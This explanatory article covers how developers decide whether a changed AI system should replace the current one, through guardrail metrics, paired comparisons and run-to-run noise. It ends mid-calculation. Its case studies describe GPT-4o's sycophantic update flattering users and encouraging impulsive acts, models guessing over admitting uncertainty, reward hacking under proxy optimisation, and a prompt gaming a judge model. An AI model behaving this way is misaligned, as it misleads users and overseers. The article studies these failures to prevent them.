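# Deciding whether a change to an AI system should replace the current version: several metrics, adversarial tests and baselines

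## What it means to promote a change to an AI system

Promotion is the decision to replace the version of an AI system in use (the incumbent) with a changed version (the candidate). Developers face this decision often. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT‑4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in roughly a year, and an update often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

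The vocabulary of promotion comes from software release practice. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for improving AI agents version by version, either makes a release candidate the next official version or discards it, which keeps a single current version instead of a growing collection of variants. Some schemes add a third outcome. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a build that narrowly misses a threshold goes on hold until engineers have looked at it.

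### What can change

An AI product consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that determines what the model receives and what happens to its output. A change can touch any of these parts:

- the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts
- the system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers
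- memory handling, which determines how much of the earlier conversation the model still receives
- retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and adds them to the model's input
- the safety filter, a separate check that stops certain requests or answers

An AI product can behave quite differently even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March and April 2026 without changing the model's weights. It lowered the default reasoning effort, began clearing older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The company later had to reverse or fix all three.

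A small edit to an AI system can change behaviour it was not meant to affect. In an invented example, an online furniture shop runs an assistant that answers questions about returns and can also cancel orders. Customers complain that it asks too many questions, so a developer adds a line to the system prompt: "Do not ask follow-up questions. Act on the information you have." Conversations about returns shrink from six messages to four, and customers rate them higher. A month later, the shop discovers a series of wrongly cancelled orders. When a customer with two open orders wrote "cancel my order", the old version asked which one, but the new version picks one without asking.

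The new line can affect conversations about cancellations even though it doesn't mention them, because the system prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation and the instruction isn't limited to returns. The developer tested the edit on returns because the complaints were about returns.

Changing only the whitespace in a prompt can change a model's results, because it alters how the text is split into the units the model processes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) measured this effect by varying the whitespace in one part of each prompt. Across ten variants of each prompt, the net score changed by between −0.4 and +1.7 points for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and by between −1.7 and +4.2 points for Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Larger models may vary less, but a developer who added a sentence to the Phi-4-mini prompt and saw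 a 4-point gain could not be confident that the sentence's meaning caused it, since whitespace alone produced a gain that large.

An application's behaviour can change even when its developer has changed nothing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes cases where the provider updates the underlying model and users' complaints are the first sign of a change. The paper recommends staying on a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and rerunning the tests after any update, however minor.

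### The stages of a release

Companies differ in the details, but a candidate usually passes through a similar series of stages. Tests that need few resources and put no user at risk come early.

The developer starts with offline benchmarks, which are stored sets of questions or tasks. The candidate produces answers, and a program, a person or another model scores them. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they contain only the situations that someone thought to include. In the furniture shop, nobody had thought of the customer with two orders.

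Experts who know the intended behaviour well can partly fill that gap by testing the candidate by hand and following up whatever seems odd. OpenAI staff informally call these sessions "vibe checks" and use them to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. The results are harder to compare across versions, since they depend on who tested and what that person was looking for.

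Safety tests check whether a model could cause harm. As of spring 2025, OpenAI could block a launch if a model failed them, though the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested how models answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For its most capable models, it added checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke failures.

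Next, the developer runs a live A/B test, randomly assigning a small share of users to the candidate and keeping a comparison group on the incumbent. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the change. The developer can compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The method's strength is that it tests the candidate on real people with real problems, but this also means that a harmful candidate harms some of them.

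If the results look good, the developer extends the candidate to everyone, ideally in steps, so that fewer people encounter a fault before someone notices it. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the system less intelligent would have a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, is the last safeguard. It works only if the developer has kept that version in working order and knows which one it was. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that trains a small model on problems the system itself proposes. It records each release's parent, and a single command restores that parent. Rollback can take longer in a large service. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to fully roll back a GPT‑4o update in April 2025.

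### Why every metric is a stand-in

The numbers from these stages are all indirect measures of the intended outcome. The furniture shop wants customers to get their problems solved, but it can only count messages and ratings. OpenAI similarly describes its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users".

Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen when people guide their decisions by a substitute for what they care about. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him calling it a throwaway line in a speech, but he stood by the wording when he applied it to machine learning decades later. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) modelled people who adjust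 the data about themselves once they know how a scoring formula will use it. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the most basic of which is noise. Suppose a candidate's measured score is its true quality plus noise. A candidate with a very high score is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. If true quality and noise both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 points above the average candidate is, on average, only 2 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

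Their other three mechanisms can all occur in the furniture shop:

- Extremal: shorter conversations went with happier customers when most ran to about six messages, and that relation may fail at two.
- Causal: conversations used to be short because the assistant had solved the problem, whereas the new line makes them short directly and cuts the link with solving anything.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims, such as a contractor whose fee depends on the message count, pushes the number down at the shop's expense.

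Benchmarks for AI models can be affected in the same ways. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways a benchmark score can stop reflecting the ability it should measure: training on public data that contains the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to please the people who rate it.

Metrics can still be useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results in which the damage from selecting on a proxy depends on how often extreme values occur. If extreme values are more common in true quality than in the proxy's error, selecting hard on the proxy keeps improving true quality. As extreme errors become more common, hard selection first stops helping and then does harm. A developer rarely knows which situation applies, so it makes sense to check a promising score against something that can fail for different reasons.

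### Goal metrics and guardrail metrics

A goal metric measures what the change should improve. A guardrail metric measures something the change need not improve but must not harm beyond a stated margin. In the furniture shop, the customer rating of return conversations is a goal metric, and the share of cancellations that were applied to the right order would have been a useful guardrail.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the streaming company Spotify uses the distinction between goal and guardrail metrics. In one example, a change should increase the minutes of music that people play, and podcast minutes serve as the guardrail because listeners might just play music instead of podcasts. Let δ be the candidate's result minus the incumbent's, on a scale where higher is better. The developer needs evidence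 that δ is above zero for a goal metric and above −ε for a guardrail metric, where ε is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the company will accept.

Every test uses a limited number of cases, so luck affects the result and the observed difference alone is not enough evidence. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from test results by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. If the current version answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and the candidate answers 82% of another 500, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the candidate may well be no better.

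The same reasoning applies to guardrails, where people forget it more easily. Failing to find serious harm is weaker evidence than ruling it out. Suppose the shop will accept a loss of 1 point on correct cancellations. If the interval runs from −0.6 to +0.8, it rules out a larger loss and the candidate passes. If it runs from −3 to +2, a larger loss is still possible, so the candidate doesn't pass, even though the observed loss is only half a point.

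A full release rule combines both kinds of metric. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, a candidate must beat the current champion on problems it did not train on. It may lose no more than 5 percentage points on any test set from earlier releases, and no more than 2 points on a frozen set of general tasks. A check that nobody ran counts as a failure, so a developer cannot pass a guardrail by skipping it.

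### Two ways to be wrong

The developer may mistakenly promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false promotion) or block one that is better. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that a company should limit the risk of these two mistakes in the decision as a whole, since controlling the error rate of each statistical test separately does not guarantee that the overall risk is limited.

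A false promotion does the most harm when many people share one system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, all of whom could encounter the same default behaviour. A rollback stops further harm but does not undo the harm already done. If nobody notices the mistake, later candidates are compared with the worse version, and a change that only restores the old quality looks like progress.

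The harm from blocking a good candidate is harder to see, because users don't complain about improvements they never received. They are left with the current version's faults, and the delay harms them if the candidate would have closed a security hole or given better answers to people in distress. For this reason, *AgentX* (2026), a system that designs and tests changes to recommendation software, blocks a change if a guardrail metric deteriorates severely but sends it to a person for review if the signal is moderate.

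With a fixed amount of testing, a stricter threshold lets through fewer worse candidates but blocks more acceptable ones. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release procedure for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The procedure estimates the probability that a candidate has become worse by a relevant amount, and blocks the candidate if that probability reaches 0.80. In simulations with 200 test items, the estimate averaged 0.638 for candidates that were actually worse, 0.249 for unchanged ones and 0.028 for better ones. Improvements were easy to distinguish, but the typical regression did not reach the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold would have blocked more regressions, but also more unchanged candidates. The cases were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real product.

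### Four kinds of evidence

More and better evidence is the way to reduce both errors together, and four kinds matter most for promotion.

Choosing several metrics that can fail separately helps keep a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. For example, the shop's ratings for returns could rise all month while cancellations went wrong.

Adversarial evaluation searches for inputs or situations in which the system fails, instead of sampling typical ones. Customers with two open orders may be too rare to noticeably affect an average, but a tester who asked what could go wrong when the system asks no follow-up questions would probably have found this case within an hour.

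A baseline is the measured performance of the current version, or of another fixed version, against which the developer compares the candidate. A score of 82% means little without the current version's score under the same conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running both versions on the same cases and applying the same promotion rule each time, because otherwise a team may forgive a regression in a release it favours and reject another release for the same fault.

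Testing a change on several model families (groups of models that share a developer and a training lineage) shows whether it works in general or only with the model used to tune it. The new line in the furniture shop's prompt might do no damage with a model that asks before any irreversible step regardless of the prompt, but a great deal with one that follows instructions literally.

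## How one favourable signal has let harmful changes through

OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in spring 2026 each released changes that had looked good in their tests, then withdrew them after users complained. Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong, but outsiders can check only parts of those accounts.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so its answers pleased users at the expense of their real interests. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

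The problem came from how OpenAI trains its updates. The company first shows the model examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

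OpenAI also has to decide how much weight each signal gets, and the weights alone can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer does, by 0.70 to 0.65.

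Those numbers are invented, but OpenAI suspects a shift of this kind occurred. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so these ratings are often useful, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

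Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but this was weak evidence about their combined effect, because a reward signal strong enough to counter one new influence may be too weak to counter several. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The candidate then went through the usual review stages. The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems,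 such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release, according to *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), a commentary by a writer on AI training. But none of these signals showed how often the model agreed with users when it shouldn't, and OpenAI based its release decision on user approval.

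The approval figures were also not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted such ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. A good result on that measure could show that the training had worked without showing that the answers helped anyone.

Lambert attributes the decision to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure over gut feeling. He thinks OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its evaluations. He also wonders whether the new model was a better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, even an accurate average over all conversations could have favoured it and hidden the cases that got worse.

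By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and started a full rollback on Monday. It then made several commitments:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
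- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first commitment is the most important for promotion because it lets a tester's doubt stop a candidate with good numbers. It does not specify how strong the doubt must be.

### Three changes to Claude Code

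Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 traces about six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | No fault |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | No loss in several weeks of testing |

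Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company made the setting easier to find and change, but most people stayed on the default. It restored the higher default after more customers said they would rather start with the more intelligent version and choose less effort for simple tasks. The tests had correctly shown a loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. More tests of the same kind would not have prevented that mistake.

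The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can consider why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session faster and cheaper to resume. Instead, the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up usage limits faster because the program could no longer reuse stored work.

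The faulty code had passed reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a long pause, such as a long lunch break, so a test that ran without a pause could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The length limits were meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write a lot. They capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. After complaints about quality, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the limits.

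A single bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, but that is less likely when both models show a drop. Losses of this size are easy to miss. If a model solves about 80% of tasks and each version is tested on its own random set, each version needs roughly 1,400 tasks before an observed drop of 3 percentage points can be distinguished from no change at the 95% level. Anthropic's account does not give the number of tasks or a confidence interval.

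The three changes were harder to diagnose together than they would have been separately. They affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Some evidence came from outside Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing towards editing first. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match the causes it identified. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt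 after Anthropic had announced their removal, so it is disputed whether the removal was complete.

Most of Anthropic's remedies address the ways its checks had failed. More of its staff will use the exact version the public gets, because internal versions had helped hide the bug. For every change to the system prompt, Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model, along with further ablations, and it will apply instructions written for one model only to that model. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried this on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

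### How accuracy hides wrong answers

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases involved many changes at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused which effect. Question-answering tests are a clearer example of a metric that favours harmful behaviour.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward models for guessing instead of admitting that they don't know an answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

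OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the newer model is 2 points worse, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older model.

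According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the test's grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The accuracy figure merges the last two categories, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from unattempted questions, even though the test records the difference.

One solution is to subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A much smaller penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer is enough to put the newer of the two OpenAI models ahead.

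Judging by accuracy can also lead a developer to reject a useful change. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model wrote two independent answers, checked whether they were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The table shows the results. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published accuracy and net scores (right minus wrong).

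| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT‑5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Accuracy fell for all four models, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have blocked the change every time. Whether that would have been right depends on how much harm a wrong answer causes. For Gemini 3 Pro, the change removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 10 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone asking about a lift's load limit would surely accept that trade, while someone who wants ideas to check later might not.

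The 2026 article recommends stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. When the rule was stated, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. But real users rarely explain how much a mistake would matter, so such tests differ from ordinary use.

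Reporting wrong answers alongside accuracy is a simpler improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* does this for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT‑5. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% in the newer version, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Because wrong answers increased, greater caution doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, a possibility that the accuracy figures alone would have left open.

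### How optimisation can spoil a good metric

Accuracy favours guessing from the start, while other metrics are a good guide until a developer optimises for them and they become less reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this loss of reliability in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

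The researchers had to judge the quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised a language model for the proxy's score. Because the optimisation never used the gold score, the researchers could use it to check whether the answers were really improving.

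The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to update the language model's weights. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a toy example in which a model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but a flaw puts the bad answer above both. With a single draw, average quality is 0.74. If the developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises to 0.84, because the choice is mostly between good and mediocre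 answers. With 100 draws and the same reward, average quality falls to 0.47, because the bad answer usually appears at least once and is then chosen.

Gao and colleagues found formulas that describe the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original. The gold score is then

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
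- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors consume it. For best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more preferences gave better results and a smaller decline. A larger language model made little difference to the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the optimisation early, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

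Normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, since it shrinks the gains from choosing higher scores but doesn't reverse them. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the answers come to differ too much from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, the proxy learns to favour length and keeps favouring it even when answers are far too long.

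The study's main weakness is that its measure of true quality was a model. Its results therefore don't cover cases where human ratings differ from what people really want, as may have happened with GPT‑4o. The study also used only one experimental setting, and its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT‑4's judgements were used to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

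It is less clear how to avoid the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their results to work out how much more data would make further optimisation safe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that each further round helps less.

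Optimising for an imperfect metric doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarises research in which quality could also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For example, if a proxy rates every answer exactly 5 points too high, optimising for it does no harm, because the order of the answers is still correct. The danger comes from errors that favour particular answers, and a developer usually doesn't know in advance which answers those are.

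### Three mechanisms and their remedies

These cases involve three different ways a good number can accompany a harmful change, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

**The metric doesn't cover the harmed quality.** This happened with the furniture shop's wrongly cancelled orders and with the Claude Code bug, where the tests did not reproduce what happened in sessions after a long break. The developer has to measure something else, because more of the same data would still leave that quality out. Somebody first has to think of the quality or notice the harm, as OpenAI's testers partly did.

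**The harm itself raises the metric.** Suppose the shop's assistant starts promising refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. The false promises would raise ratings taken at the end of the conversation. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion, just as a longer SimpleQA would still favour the model that guesses. The developer can change the scoring so that the harm lowers the score, or add a guardrail metric that can block the candidate regardless of the ratings.

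**The metric stops tracking the goal under optimisation.** Perhaps the shop finds that, in a thousand old conversations, high ratings usually went with solved problems. It then lets a program rewrite the prompt hundreds of times and keep whatever raises the rating. The old check is weak evidence that high ratings still mean solved problems, because the program may have found a kind of conversation that was rare or absent among those thousand. Wahi describes a real case in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the system's precision in identifying defects had not improved.

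More than one mechanism can operate in the same release. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it relied on user approval, which can increase when a model is too agreeable. Lambert believes over-optimisation also played a part. This is plausible because OpenAI had trained on user ratings, but the company has not published measurements showing quality peaking and then falling as training continued.

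To detect that third problem, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking repeatedly whether the proxy still ranks cases in the same order as an independent measure of quality. If the average score rises while this agreement weakens, the original reason for trusting the score is disappearing. The check needs new independent judgements, often from people, so a developer who optimises continuously has to keep collecting them.

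## Measuring the baseline before the change

The baseline needs as much care as the candidate's own result, since an error of 3 points in either one shifts the apparent gain by 3 points. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the incumbent. Keep the exact model version, system prompt, tools, filters, settings and searchable documents, so that the old version can still run once the new one is ready.
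2. Before looking at any results from the candidate, choose the test cases, the script that runs them and the judge that scores the answers.
3. Run the incumbent at least twice. Any difference between these runs is noise, because nothing has changed.
4. Run the candidate with the same script, settings, judge and cases, on the same kind of machine.
5. Compare the two versions case by case as well as on average.

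The furniture shop would therefore rerun its old prompt even if it had a score from last month. The model's provider may have changed something since then, and a score high enough to get the prompt adopted was probably partly luck. A new run removes the luck of that particular run, and new test cases remove the luck of questions that happened to suit the prompt.

### Why published scores make poor baselines

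If the incumbent's score is taken from a leaderboard or an announcement, it may come from a different test than the new version's score, even if both tests have the same name. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score reflects how efficiently an AI system plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave it to GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, using two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

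The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is equal:

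| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize compares models on the Standard harness and uses the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with its own provider's features. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes one such comparison, which spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. It set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against 7.8% on the Standard harness for GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The apparent gain was 92 points, but on the Standard harness it was 55. Astra was far ahead either way, but the same mistake could make the worse of two closely matched models look better.

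The computing resources available during a test can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests an AI agent on command-line tasks. With the same model, harness and tasks, the agent scored 6 points higher without limits on memory and other resources than with strict ones. Strict limits sometimes stopped a program during a brief peak in memory use, while generous limits let the agent install large software packages and try approaches that would otherwise have failed. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. It also noticed, without measuring it formally, that success rates varied with the time of day, so it makes sense to alternate between the two versions during a test instead of running one in the morning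 and the other at night.

The test can change too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published a repaired version, 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. A candidate tested on 2.1 could therefore appear to beat an incumbent tested on 2.0 without being any better. The same can happen when a provider updates a judge model. If the developer has stored the answers from both the candidate and the incumbent, the new judge can grade them all again.

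### Running the incumbent against itself

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same version can pass a test case in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software faults. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. One agent solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer who got the worst run for the current version and the best for an identical candidate would have seen a gain of 5 percentage points.

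Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not solve the problem, because small differences in how the hardware and software carry out the calculations can still change a word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, after which the agent could end up with a different strategy for solving the task.

The spread between identical runs determines how many runs a developer needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, a standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

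runs ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 95% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 1.5 points, this gives about 9 runs for a 2-point difference and about 35 for a 1-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites almost the same figures, 9 and 36, from the SWE-bench experiment. Halving the difference requires four times as many runs, so a team that hopes to confirm an improvement of half a point on such a test will probably find that it can't afford to.

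An average score can be stable even when the results of individual tests are not. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents, reports five runs of the model GLM‑5.1 with identical settings. The overall score had a standard deviation of just under 1 point on a 100-point scale, but of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A candidate's failure on one of those 16 in a single run may therefore have nothing to do with the change, while a failure on one of the 15 that always passed deserves a closer look.

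Repeating the same test reveals only some of the noise in its results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of these questions instead of other equally good ones. If each version always gave the same answer to a given question, rerunning the test would show no noise, but one version could still have won because the questions happened to suit it. An interval for the difference between two versions has to account for both kinds of noise.

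### The paired comparison

Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 cases, once each, with these results:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 650 | 50 |
| Incumbent wrong | 80 | 220 |

The incumbent is right in 700 cases and the candidate in 730, an observed gain of 3.0 percentage points. In 130 cases only one version is right, the candidate in 80 and the incumbent in 50. If the versions were equally good, each of those 130 cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

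For a confidence interval, let n be the number of cases, w the share the candidate wins and l the share it loses. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for the net number of wins.

- Gain: d = w − l = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03
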